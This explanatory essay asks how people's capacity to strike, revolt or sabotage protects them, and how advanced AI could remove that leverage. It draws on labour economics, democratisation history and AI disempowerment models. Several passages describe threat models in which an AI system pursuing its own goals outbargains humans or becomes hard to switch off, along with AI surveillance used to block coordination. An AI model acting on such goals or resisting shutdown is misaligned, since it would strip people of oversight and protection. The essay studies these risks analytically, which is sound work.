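# Power relevance: the human capacity to disrupt and how advanced AI could remove it

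## What power relevance means and why AI might end it

Power relevance is the degree to which those who run a system must take people into account because people could disrupt it. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and a crowd can bring down a government or break a machine. Employers and rulers who know this have a reason to treat people better than they otherwise might. Several writers on AI argue that this reason could disappear once AI systems do the work, staff the security forces and detect resistance early.

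A strike at Air Canada, the country's largest airline, is an ordinary example of the human capacity to disrupt. Its flight attendants walked out early on a Saturday in August 2025, largely over unpaid work while planes were on the ground. The strike affected about 130,000 travellers a day, according to OPB's *Air Canada says flights will resume Tuesday night after flight attendants strike* (2025). The jobs minister, Patty Hajdu, tried to end it by imposing binding arbitration, and the Canada Industrial Relations Board ordered the staff back by 2 p.m. on Sunday. The union, which represented 10,000 attendants, said it would defy the order, and the airline shelved its plan to restart flights that day, as Gillies (2025) reported for the Associated Press. By Tuesday the two sides had a tentative deal with pay rises and at least 60 minutes of ground pay per flight. Air Canada had meanwhile suspended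 its profit forecasts for the quarter and the year, according to Gulf News' *After days of flight chaos, Air Canada strike ends as ‘tentative’ deal*. The attendants did not get all they wanted, and 99.1% of those voting rejected the wage portion of the deal in a ratification vote that closed on 6 September, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Air Canada flight attendants strike*.

Still, they had won a concession despite a direct legal order. The minister had the authority to send them back to work, but she had no other crews to put on the planes.

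### Leverage, withdrawal and sabotage

"Power relevance" is not an established term in political science. The nearest established idea comes from Frances Fox Piven, an American social scientist who has spent her career studying protest by the poor. In *The Power of Disruption*, an interview with Minnite (2015), Piven called it "interdependent, disruptive power" and defined disruption as the withdrawal of cooperation in a complex system of interdependencies. In her view, protest sometimes works because of the part the protesters play in the division of labour and what stops when they refuse to play it, not because of noise and disorder.

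Power relevance covers damage as well as the refusal covered by Piven's idea. *Leverage* is the ability to win a concession by credibly threatening a loss. The *target* is whoever the disruption would hurt, such as an employer, a government or, in some recent work, an AI system. *Withdrawal* is disruption by refusing to contribute something the target needs, such as work, obedience or data. *Sabotage* is disruption by deliberate damage, and it works even if the target needs nothing from the saboteur.

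Leverage becomes visible when somebody makes a demand in a dispute, but power relevance can influence decisions for years without any demand. An airline that considers the risk of a strike when it sets pay is responding to its crews' power relevance, even if they never strike. An observer who counted only strikes would miss this influence.

Withdrawal and sabotage need separate names because AI threatens them in different ways. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model of bargaining between the human population and a population of AI systems. In the model, human leverage has two sources. The first is the AI's dependence on what people supply. Once the AI can manage without them, a strike would fail. The second is the harm people can do if bargaining fails, which matters only in proportion to what the AI can produce. Unless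 people's capacity to do harm grows as fast as AI capability, this leverage shrinks towards zero, and sabotage would fail because the target could absorb the damage.

### Votes, wages and moral standing

Power relevance is easy to confuse with other things that make a person count, such as formal authority (the rights that rules confer). Authority and effective control can be separated, as they were in Canada, and AI could separate them less visibly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which civilisation might fail, describes an organisation that keeps the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system but finds it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

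The vote is a harder case than an arbitration order because it is a right that also creates leverage. Piven described elections as a "constructed interdependence" in which nearly everyone has a resource that the people at the top depend on, since voters can remove them from office. But politicians depend on voters only as long as they accept election results. Power relevance concerns what would happen to a government that stopped accepting them, and whether tax officials, soldiers and truck drivers would keep working for it.

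Power relevance also differs from market value. Piven's example was the nannies and cleaners of New York or London, who are paid little but whose absence would keep lawyers, accountants and managers at home. Their wages are a poor guide to what would stop without them. Moral standing is a person's claim to have their interests count, and it does not depend on what the person can stop. An infant has full moral standing but no power relevance. Calling a group irrelevant in this sense describes its bargaining position and implies nothing about its worth.

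Four people show how far these things can separate.

Pensioners have votes, incomes and moral standing, but no jobs to walk away from, so by the definition above their power relevance is close to nil. Yet *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, Borretti's essay on AI and political power, counts retired people as the most powerful group in every Western country. Borretti attributes this to the people who do have the jobs and the guns, who keep the existing arrangement going because they do not want chaos. On that reading, other people's leverage protects pensioners. Their position could also be evidence that institutions can look after people who have no leverage. Which reading is right affects how much protection people could expect from institutions if AI removed everyone's leverage.

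Power grid operators have one vote each and may earn middling salaries, but they work at a *choke point*, a step that few people control and on which much other activity depends. If they withdrew their work or damaged the equipment, a city would notice within minutes. Only the operators have this leverage, not the city as a whole. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group controls something the AI depends on. The group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI gives no weight to the group's interests. Everyone else needs the AI to be well aligned, meaning that it gives weight to their interests, at a much earlier stage, and the group decides whether to share its advantage with them.

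A professional may be highly paid for essential work and still have little power to disrupt the firm, if it could replace them within a week. That power depends on *substitutability*, the share of a system's output that the target can keep up without the people who withdraw. Mohseni proves that when an AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut one another. Each group then gets only what it would have had with no agreement, however much the AI depends on the input. The groups can avoid this by acting together, as a union does. Piven's nannies are in the same position, since any one of them is easy to replace and her argument is about what happens when they all stop working.

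A lone hacker who can shut down a hospital network has a capacity for sabotage that most citizens lack, and does not need a job, a vote or colleagues to use it. But this capacity does not always give the hacker leverage. If the attack is anonymous and comes without a demand, the target has nobody to make a concession to and will spend its money on better defences. A hacker who can credibly threaten to attack again does have leverage, but it is used for extortion and wins nothing for the public.

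### Peasants, and people after AI

Borretti's argument centres on coordination, which individual cases leave out. Medieval peasants grew all the food, so in principle they could have starved their lords into almost any concession. But they were illiterate, poor and scattered, and could not organise to use this leverage. People in industrial societies kept the material leverage and gained the means to organise, because they could read, had some money and lived close together in cities. Borretti expects advanced AI to reverse the peasants' situation. People would be in constant communication and might be well educated, but they would have nothing to withhold.

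Borretti sums this up by saying that a group has power if and only if it has coordination and either violence or work. The formula initially included only violence and coordination, which fits a military elite but not the voters of a modern democracy, who have a say in politics without threatening anybody with weapons. Borretti's explanation is that voters do the work that feeds the army and pays the police, and could stop.

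This argument holds even without mass unemployment. Borretti considers Alex Imas's forecast that as machines take over the production of commodities, jobs will move to a "relational sector" of care, teaching, hospitality, craft and the arts, where customers pay partly for the human element. Suppose the forecast is right and everyone has a pleasant job. Borretti writes that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters then went on strike.

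Borretti raises two objections to the formula. The first is that the Soviet Union had a literate population and fairly modern communications, yet its workers did not convert their economic importance into political rights. Borretti answers that censorship and surveillance had destroyed their ability to coordinate. The second is that rich countries have been moving into services for decades without becoming more authoritarian, though the formula seems to predict that they would. Borretti answers that office workers have been free-riding on truck drivers and dockers. France's economy is about 80% services, but workers in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country. Borretti is rightly uneasy about this second reply. It implies that democracies could look healthy until the last material job disappeared, so no evidence available before then could count against the reply.

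### The argument in four premises

Different writers stress different parts of the case that AI could end power relevance, but its structure is fairly constant:

1. Rulers and owners have served people partly because people could disrupt them.
2. People could disrupt them because rulers and owners needed people, or because people could do damage that was costly to prevent.
3. Advanced AI can replace the people and make prevention cheap.
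4. Nothing else is sure to protect people as well.

If all four hold, people lose a protection they now have and cannot count on a substitute. Their position would be less secure, though this does not mean that anyone will mistreat them. The conclusion applies whether the target is a government, a company or an AI system pursuing its own goals.

Some argue that rulers serve people partly because they need them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy ultimately rests on the idea that the economy cannot run without the population. If people lose that economic leverage, he warned, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says governments have a self-interested reason to look after the public, because happier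 and healthier people are more productive workers, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, that reason would disappear, much as critics of oil-rich "rentier states" say it does where rulers live on oil income instead of taxes.

Needing workers also limits what powerful people can attempt. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone running an enterprise that large has had to persuade many people that it is good, or at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI workforce would remove the need to persuade them.

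The premise about AI contains two claims. The first is that AI could replace people, so withdrawing their cooperation would have no force. The second is that AI could make it easy to prevent sabotage and, just as important, coordination. Borretti imagines an AI analyst of superhuman ability assigned to every citizen, and Amodei observes that AI could transcribe and cross-reference conversations held in public places on a scale that no human staff could manage. Both claims apply to the security forces, where Amodei's main fear is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without the cooperation of other humans. By Borretti's formula, surveillance alone could be enough to end people's power, since a population that cannot coordinate has none, however much its rulers need its work.

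That leaves law, elections, habit and goodwill, along with whatever concern for people that developers manage to build into AI systems. The last premise is that these may work, but nobody can rely on them. Borretti thinks liberal democracy might survive through inertia after it stops needing voters, but calls that arrangement fragile. Mohseni argues that a law needs somebody to enforce it if it is to bind when people have no leverage, and if the enforcer is an AI, people's safety depends on that AI's values.

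### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud made the argument most fully in a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing human participation. Small improvements in AI would be enough to cause this, provided they keep coming and organisations keep adopting them. The argument doesn't require the sudden loss of control imagined in much earlier writing on AI risk, in which a powerful system escapes or seizes command.

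The paper distinguishes two ways in which people keep large systems serving their interests. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from the system's reliance on them. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them healthy and educated, even if no voter asks for a clinic or a school. The paper argues that both kinds of control weaken as AI takes over human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state.

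Competition drives the process. A firm that keeps people in jobs that machines do better loses ground to rivals that do not, and states face similar pressure from other states. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, and nobody has to intend the overall result. Normally one part of society can correct another, as when voters tax an industry that is hurting them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of correction to weaken too, because losses of human influence reinforce one another. Economic power shapes culture and politicians' decisions, so people who lose it also lose influence over both.

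Implicit control is broader than power relevance, because some of it involves no possible threat. A benefits office may treat claimants decently because its clerks have relatives on benefits, even if nobody fears a strike. Automating the office would remove that influence along with the clerks' ability to stop work. Power relevance is the part of implicit control that works through what people could disrupt, plus sabotage, which people can carry out even when nobody relies on them.

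*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind unrealistically treat technical progress as separate from society. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies the thesis to everyday AI use in a study of how people use chatbots. It considers teams of humans and AI whose output no longer reflects the values that people working alone would have expressed. If such teams are more efficient, they will displace people working alone, and more of the work that matters to an economy or a culture will drift from human values, even though humans are still nominally doing it.

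## When a threat to disrupt works

The case that AI could end power relevance rests on the idea that leverage comes from other people's dependence. Richard Emerson, a sociologist at the University of Cincinnati, gave a simple version of this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to treating power as something that a person or group has, because one person commonly dominates a second while giving way to a third. Calling somebody powerful therefore means little until we know over whom. In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something that A can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so.

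Emerson illustrated this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and so take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicted that A would gradually dominate their games, although B is as good a playmate as before. Workers whose employer acquires a capable AI system would be in B's position. They could keep their skills and still lose power, because their power came from what the employer could not do without them.

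The same account fits sabotage, since Emerson counted the ability to hinder a person's goals as well as the ability to help. A pipeline company depends on the people who live along the route not to damage the pipe. The company can guard the pipe instead of relying on their restraint, and the cheaper guarding becomes, the less it depends on them.

Emerson thought the weaker side could restore the balance in four ways. It can stop wanting what the stronger side offers, or find it elsewhere. It can give the stronger side a new reason to value the relationship, such as status. Or it can combine with others so that the stronger side has nowhere else to go, as workers do when they form a union. AI weakens this last remedy most. A union works by closing off the employer's alternatives, but even a union of every worker would leave the employer the option of using AI.

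### What a threat needs

Dependence makes a concession possible, but a group that the target depends on can still come away with nothing. For a threat to succeed, five conditions have to hold:

1. The disruption would cost the target a lot.
2. The target has poor substitutes for what the group withholds, or poor defences against the damage.
3. The group can coordinate and hold out.
4. The target believes that the group would carry out the threat.
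5. Conceding costs the target less than repressing or replacing the group.

Employers and unions both try to change these conditions long before a dispute starts. The economists Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) held that most union power comes from the threat to strike. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* describes how each side tries to alter that threat. A firm may stockpile 30 days of inventory before a strike deadline, sign a mutual aid pact with its competitors or plan to hire replacements. A union may arrange strike pay from its national organisation so that members can hold out longer.

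During a strike at Mackay Radio in San Francisco in the 1930s, the company filled the strikers' jobs with staff from its offices in other parts of the country. Harris (2002) recounts in *Coase's Paradox* that the company promised eleven of these replacements they could stay, and five did. When the strike ended, it took back some of the strikers but refused five prominent union leaders, which made leading the next strike more dangerous. Harris describes the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in the case as leaving a large exception in Congress's protection of the right to strike.

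Even an enormous threat can fail if nobody believes it. A *credible threat* is one that would hurt the target and that the target believes the group would carry out. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give an extreme example of a threat that isn't credible. Citizens threaten to blow up the world, themselves included, unless the elite gives them all its money. If the elite refuses, the citizens will not do it, because they are better off poor than dead. An elite that understands this will refuse. Strike pay makes a threat to strike more credible because the strikers lose less. A threat to wreck a city's power supply is less credible when the people making it live in the city, because they would lose power too.

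### Free riders and divided groups

Coordination is difficult even when everyone in a group wants the same thing. A successful revolt changes society for all the poor, including those who stayed at home. But a rebel gives up wages and risks punishment, and one more participant rarely decides the outcome. Each person therefore does better by letting others take the risk, and if everyone reasons this way, there is no revolt. This is the *free-rider problem*, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous in 1965. Strikes face it too, because a pay rise often also goes to people who kept working.

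Acemoglu and Robinson discuss several ways a movement can get people to take part. It can persuade its members that taking part is worthwhile for its own sake. It can reward participants with money or goods that they keep even if the revolt fails. It can also limit the gains from success to those who took part, which they call exclusion and consider the most common method in practice. They cite Samuel Popkin's study of the Vietnamese revolution. The communist-led Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated, although party doctrine favoured collective farms. Peasants who had gained land and lower rents then went out of their way to warn the Viet Minh when French soldiers were near. Such rewards can mobilise people for any purpose. During the Rwandan genocide, local officials used cash, food and the chance to loot to draw hesitant people into killing.

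If people who don't take part can be excluded from the winnings, joining makes sense when a participant's share outweighs the personal risk and effort. Surveillance increases that risk by making each participant more likely to be punished. It also gives organisers less time to build a following before the police find them. Even people who would gladly join may stay at home because they expect everyone else to, and a government can encourage that expectation by suppressing news of who is willing to join.

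A target can also divide a group by treating its members differently, as Mackay did when it took back only some of the strikers. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models this danger for people whose work AI might take over. In the model, one movement wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people, and the other wants no limits on replacing them. The restricting movement has m parts, and the replacement movement has n parts and k times the restricting movement's total strength. In each battle, one part from each side fights, and the restricting side wins with probability 1/(1 + km/n). Each result moves the front line by one part, and a side loses the conflict when the line has passed through all its parts.

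Suppose the replacement side is divided into ten parts and has four times the opposition's total strength. By Park and Tegmark's formula, the opposition wins with probability 0.60 if it is united, 0.39 if it is split in two, and about 0.001 if it is split into five. Unity matters less when the two sides have equal total strength. An opposition in four parts then does slightly better than a united one, winning with probability 0.97 rather than 0.90, because it can survive losing a battle.

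Why would people stay divided against a strong opponent? In the model, each member compares the cost of helping now with the expected benefit later. Let b be the benefit that victory would bring in each future period, c the immediate cost of uniting, r the rate at which the member discounts the future, and Δ the increase in the chance of victory. The member refuses to unite if

b × Δ / (eʳ − 1) < c.

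People may refuse because they care little about the future, or because they underestimate how much defeat would hurt them. Some expect to gain from the other side's victory, which makes b negative. Others think they are certain to lose or certain to win, so Δ seems close to zero. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists who heard in 2022 that AI art was overhyped and decided to wait. Within a year, image models had improved so much that many artists lost their income.

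The model probably exaggerates how fragile a movement is, because any single member can veto unity in it, while a union can usually strike with a majority. Park and Tegmark support the model with selected historical cases and statements by leaders of AI companies. They acknowledge that the statements do not prove an intent to divide anyone. They are also too quick to treat people who side with the opponent as mistaken. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers could form a powerful bloc with AI entrepreneurs to defend the industry that pays them. These people might be right about their own interests, at least while their jobs last.

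AI may also make a population easier to divide. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval but does not know what it will want approved in future. A divided public is easier to swing, so the elite has a reason to divide it, and does so faster as AI lowers the cost of persuasion. When rival elites alternate in power, a leader may instead prefer a cohesive public, because a divided one is also easier for the rival to win back. The danger is therefore clearest where one group already has no serious rival.

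### A strike in numbers

An employer facing a strike has to decide how much to give up to avoid it. The economist John Hicks analysed this choice in 1932 with what he called a concession curve. Pantsios and Polachek (2017) explain that a strike reduces the firm's output and profit, while a higher wage reduces its profit for years to come. The curve shows the highest wage the employer would pay to avoid a strike of each expected length.

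A simpler calculation treats the concession as a single sum. Let p be the chance that the strike holds, D the number of days it would last, L the loss per day if the affected output stopped completely, and s the substitutability of the strikers. The most that the employer will concede is then

p × D × L × (1 − s).

In an invented example, p = 0.5, D = 20 and L = $100 million. If the employer can maintain 20% of its output without the strikers (s = 0.2), it will concede up to $800 million. If AI raises that share to 95%, it will concede at most $50 million, even though the workers are just as organised and willing to strike. A demand for $300 million succeeds only while s is below 0.7.

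Now suppose that s is 0.2 and the employer can buy automation for $200 million that raises it to 0.95. The employer would still expect to lose $50 million in a strike, so automating costs $250 million in all. That is less than conceding $300 million, so the employer does better to automate, which removes most of the union's leverage. A union that saw this coming would ask for less. But even before the employer installs any machines, the option to automate caps what the union can win at $250 million, down from $800 million.

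Repeated disputes strengthen the employer's incentive to automate. Conceding $300 million twice would cost $600 million, while automating once and facing two strikes would cost $300 million. These sums exclude the wages that automation would save and the cost of running the machines. If the wage savings exceed the running costs, the employer has a reason to automate even if nobody threatens to strike.

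Under the formula, an employer could also avoid the loss without AI by holding a 30-day stockpile of finished goods, which would outlast the 20-day strike. An airline cannot stockpile flights, which is one reason cabin crew could do so much damage to Air Canada in a few days.

Substitutability (s) measures how much output would continue without the workers, so it can stay low even after machines have taken over most of the tasks. Suppose AI does 95% of the work at a port but only people can operate the cranes. If the crane operators walk out, no containers move and s is close to zero. They control a choke point and may have more leverage than workers had before, because fewer people have to agree to strike. That leverage also gives the employer a strong reason to automate the cranes next.

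### When revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson apply similar reasoning to revolt. Suppose the rich receive a share θ of national income and the poor majority receives the rest, 1 − θ. A revolt destroys a share μ of income and leaves the poor to divide the remaining 1 − μ. The poor gain by revolting if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, which is the same as saying that

θ > μ.

Revolt is more attractive to the poor when inequality is high and when revolt would destroy little income. The rich can often prevent a revolt by sharing enough income to make it unprofitable. If the rich receive 60% of national income (θ = 0.6) and a revolt would destroy 40% of it (μ = 0.4), the poor have 40% now and could have 60% of the original total after a revolt. The rich would therefore have to transfer at least 20% of national income to prevent one.

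This condition assumes that a revolt succeeds once the poor have managed to organise it. AI in the security forces would undermine that assumption. A simple extension, which is not part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, adds a chance of success q and supposes that failure leaves the poor with nothing. Revolt then pays if

q(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

The table compares a society in which a revolt would probably succeed with a more unequal one in which it would almost certainly fail. The figures are again invented.

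| | Revolt likely to succeed | Revolt likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Income share of the rich, θ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share of income destroyed, μ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of success, q | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Expected income share from revolt, q(1 − μ) | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Income share without revolt, 1 − θ | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Does revolt pay? | Yes | No |

In the first society, the rich have to give up at least 8% of national income to prevent a revolt. In the second, they don't have to give up anything, although the poor receive only a quarter as much. The poor in the first society would need a two-in-three chance of success to revolt. Greater inequality lowers that threshold to one in six in the second society, but the poor there have only a one-in-twenty chance, so they can't credibly threaten to revolt.

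The assumption that the poor lose everything if a revolt fails is harsh, but the result for the second society does not depend on it. If unsuccessful rebels kept half their previous income, the expected share from revolt would rise only to about 0.08, still below 0.10. If failure went unpunished, however, even a small chance of success would make revolt worthwhile whenever θ exceeded μ. AI that identifies participants after a protest could therefore deter the next one even if it did not help the police control the streets.

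### Promises made under threat

Even when people frighten a ruler into making a concession, the ruler may withdraw it once the threat has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with the English Peasants' Revolt of 1381. Rebels angered by a poll tax and feudal obligations marched on London, captured the Tower and killed the Archbishop of Canterbury. Richard II met them and agreed to abolish serfdom and let them rent land cheaply. After a squire killed their leader, Wat Tyler, the king promised again to meet their demands and the crowd went home. He then revoked the pardons he had granted, and the authorities executed surviving leaders. Richard claimed that his promises were not legally binding because he had made them under threat.

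This is a *commitment problem*, because a person who makes a promise under threat may have no reason to keep it once the threat has passed. Businesses usually solve this with contracts that courts enforce, but the people who control the state also control the courts, so their promises have no such enforcer. A ruler who expects the crowd to come back has some reason to keep a promise. Otherwise, the remedy is to hand the decision to the people who benefit from it. Extending the vote to the poor majority does this by letting them set the taxes that pay for redistribution.

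In its background to the prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) uses the same problem to explain why harmful institutions last. Rulers adopt these institutions to extract resources from the population, and the institutions often persist because neither side can rely on promises about what would follow a reform.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, modelled when an elite's promise to share income might be enough to prevent a revolt. In their model, the poor can threaten revolt only in some periods, and an elite that keeps power shares income only in those periods. Suppose each period is a year and people value a payment next year at 95% of the same payment now. A vote that secured the same transfer every year for ever would be worth 20 annual transfers. If the threat returned in only one year in ten, the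 elite's promise would be worth 2.9 transfers, and the poor would have good reason to insist on the vote. If it returned in nine years out of ten, the promise would be worth 18.1, and they might accept it. A population organised well enough to threaten revolt in most years may therefore get redistribution without the vote.

The exact boundary between these outcomes is less certain than the reasoning behind it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the paper. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, identifies the proposition about this boundary as the part corrected. The comment treats democratisation as a matter of degree, whereas the original model allowed only full democratisation or none.

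By this calculation, a promise of redistribution is worth only one annual transfer to people who expect AI to remove their leverage permanently next year, because they could not enforce later transfers. They therefore have a strong reason to demand lasting institutions while they can still threaten disruption. Workers are in a similar position if their employer could raise their pay this year and automate their jobs the next. A contract that fixed wages but did not cover automation would not protect them.

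The vote solves the problem only if nobody can take it back. The 2000 model assumes that voting rights are permanent, but *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) allows the elite to mount coups. Coups are more tempting in a recession, when there is less income to lose in the turmoil. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes, but the elite has no more reason to trust this promise than the poor had to trust the elite's. In the model, very unequal societies may swing between democracy and dictatorship.

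### What the models leave out

One explanation for strikes is that the employer knows something the union does not. If both knew the cost of a strike, they should be able to settle beforehand and share what it would have wasted. In Cramton and Tracy's model in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, only the firm knows at the outset how much an agreement is worth to it. AI is likely to make such ignorance more common, because a union may be unable to check how much of its members' work a new system could do, and the employer has an incentive to exaggerate.

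Missing information cannot be the whole explanation. *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes* (Sopher, 1990) reports an experiment in which people with complete information bargained over a sum of money that shrank each period. They still frequently failed to agree, and the disagreements persisted over time. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas attribute some strikes to solidarity, to a wish to build a reputation and to the internal politics of unions. A strike can also be worthwhile if it strengthens the union's position in later disputes. People may therefore resist even when the arithmetic above suggests that they should give in. A target that knows this will take their threats more seriously, but even determined workers cannot make a strike costly if machines are doing the work.

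The revolution model also treats the rich as one player and the poor as another. Real rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to act, and the chance of success q depends partly on what those people do. Rulers also have reasons other than fear for sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson consider whether elites extended the vote because their values had changed, or because one faction wanted new supporters against another. They think the threat of revolution mattered more in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, but a model built on threats cannot be used to estimate how much the other motives would achieve without that threat.

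Both calculations assume that people's wants stay fixed, but Emerson thought they could change. He described "cost reduction", in which people under someone else's power change their values so that meeting that person's demands hurts less. He suggested that this might explain the apparently painless loss of freedom among members of low castes. People who lost their leverage to AI might adapt in the same way, and a government that used protest to judge how well it was treating them would then see little wrong.

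## Whether the power to disrupt has won people rights

The argument about AI starts from the claim that rulers and owners have served people partly because people could disrupt them. The history of the vote is a good test of this claim because elites began sharing political power with people they had excluded, and historians know roughly when they did so and under what pressure. But the same reforms can fit three explanations. Rulers may have feared disruption. They may have needed something from people, such as military service or skilled work, and granted rights in exchange. Or those who already had a say may have come to believe that excluding everyone else was wrong.

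Fear and need overlap, since a government that needs soldiers also has reason to fear that they will refuse to fight. But need can also lead powerful people to benefit others without any threat. A factory owner may support public schools because educated workers produce more, even if no worker threatens to leave. For the argument about AI, the most important question is how much beliefs helped win people rights, because AI could remove both the fear and the need, while a belief that people deserve a vote doesn't depend on whether they can help or harm a ruler.

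### Reform under threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extend the vote to prevent revolution, and they compared this theory with the history of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In each country they found serious unrest shortly before the main reforms. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of riots. A riot in London's Hyde Park in July 1866 preceded the act of 1867, which made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. Swedish conservatives defeated a proposal for full male suffrage in 1917 but gave way the next year, when workers were protesting at home and the German monarchy was collapsing.

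Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was inevitable and tried to limit the damage to themselves, rather than extending the vote simply to win new supporters. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 act, but it increased the electorate by 145% in the boroughs, where they were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong. They lost the election the following year. The new voters gained from reform, as British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927 and the tax system became more progressive.

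This evidence is a narrative about four countries, with no statistical test, so it cannot show how much a threat raised the chance of reform. Scholars also disagree about how serious the threat was. Dasgupta and Ziblatt describe one view that British reform was unusually calm and another that attributes it to constitutional crises or the threat of mass revolution.

A further difficulty is that some threats failed. The Chartists, a mass movement for working men's votes, campaigned through the 1830s and 1840s, but Parliament did not extend the vote again until 1867. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, but it also points to large demonstrations that produced no obvious reform.

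In the late nineteenth century, Germany had a strong labour movement and the largest left-wing party in Europe. Its men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but that parliament could not appoint ministers. Prussia, which dominated the empire, also gave the rich more voting power than the poor. Workers received sickness insurance, accident insurance and pensions in the 1880s instead of effective control over the government. Acemoglu and Robinson's model can accommodate this, since it allows a well-organised population to get redistribution without the vote. But the theory then fits both unrest followed by reform and unrest followed by welfare payments, which makes it hard to refute with cases like these.

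The best-known evidence about motives is a remark by Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government passed the 1832 act. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him as introducing the reform in 1831 to "prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, traced the quotation and found that it joins two separate statements. Grey told the House of Lords in November 1830, before there was a bill, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." The other statement, opposing universal suffrage and the secret ballot, comes from a newspaper article published a year later.

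Osborne argues that Grey used "revolution" to mean a sweeping change to the electoral system, not an uprising, and that moderate reform would make such a change unnecessary. This is plausible, but shortly before the famous sentence, Grey said he wanted to satisfy the public without endangering the country's institutions by "sudden change and violent disturbance". The remark is too ambiguous to prove either reading. The sequence of events is better evidence that unrest mattered. The Lords rejected the bill in October 1831, riots followed, and the Lords passed it the next June.

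Comparisons between places are more informative than a politician's words. Aidt and Franck (2015) studied the Swing riots of 1830, an uprising of farm labourers, and the general election of 1831, in which only 344,000 people could vote. They measured voters' exposure to the riots in each constituency and found that those who had seen the violence first-hand were more inclined to elect politicians who favoured reform.

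Aidt and Franck reached a more complicated result in a related study, which followed constituencies over time. The 1831 election was essential to the reform's success, and political violence helped to elect a Parliament that would consider reform. The violence did not influence how members then voted on the bill, but orderly demonstrations, political meetings and petitions did, and they helped the bill pass. Neither study can show what voters were thinking. Someone who watched labourers riot might have feared them or decided that they had a genuine grievance.

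The act gave the labourers almost nothing. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. Osborne reprints an 1831 article from the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, that compares the government to a rich man who owes twenty people a sovereign each. He gets worn out by their demands, pays the five most influential in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The five represent the middle class. If the article was right, the threat of a broad uprising won rights for those the government most wanted to draw away from it, and left the rest with fewer allies.

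### Armed citizens and educated workers

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviews research on the rise of democracy and thinks rulers' fear of losing power is unlikely to have been the main cause. If rulers shared power because they were afraid of their subjects, countries with heavily armed citizens should be more democratic, but Von Knebel reports little correlation between the two. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but rebels still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

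But guns are a poor measure of the power to disrupt. Railway workers can stop trains without owning guns, and a country where many people own rifles may have no unions. A government can also fear a revolt it expects to defeat, because suppressing it would be expensive. Von Knebel mentions this reply but gives it little weight.

The choice of cases is a larger problem. Von Knebel concentrates on transitions that rulers started or assisted and sets revolutions aside, partly because peaceful transitions have been more common and more durable. This excludes many of the cases in which rulers' fear would be easiest to see. Even so, Von Knebel cites Acemoglu and Robinson's four countries as examples of elites trying to prevent unrest. The review is good evidence that private weapons do not secure democracy, but weaker evidence that rulers had little to fear.

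Von Knebel puts more weight on economic development, on armies that needed willing recruits and on industries that needed educated workers. Development could make democracy less frightening to the rich if it narrowed the gap between rich and poor, since the poor would then demand less redistribution. It could have the same effect if wealth became easier to move abroad, because a government can't tax mobile wealth very heavily. In this account, inequality makes elites resist democracy because they have more to lose, whereas in the usual account, such as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, it pushes them towards democracy by making revolt attractive.

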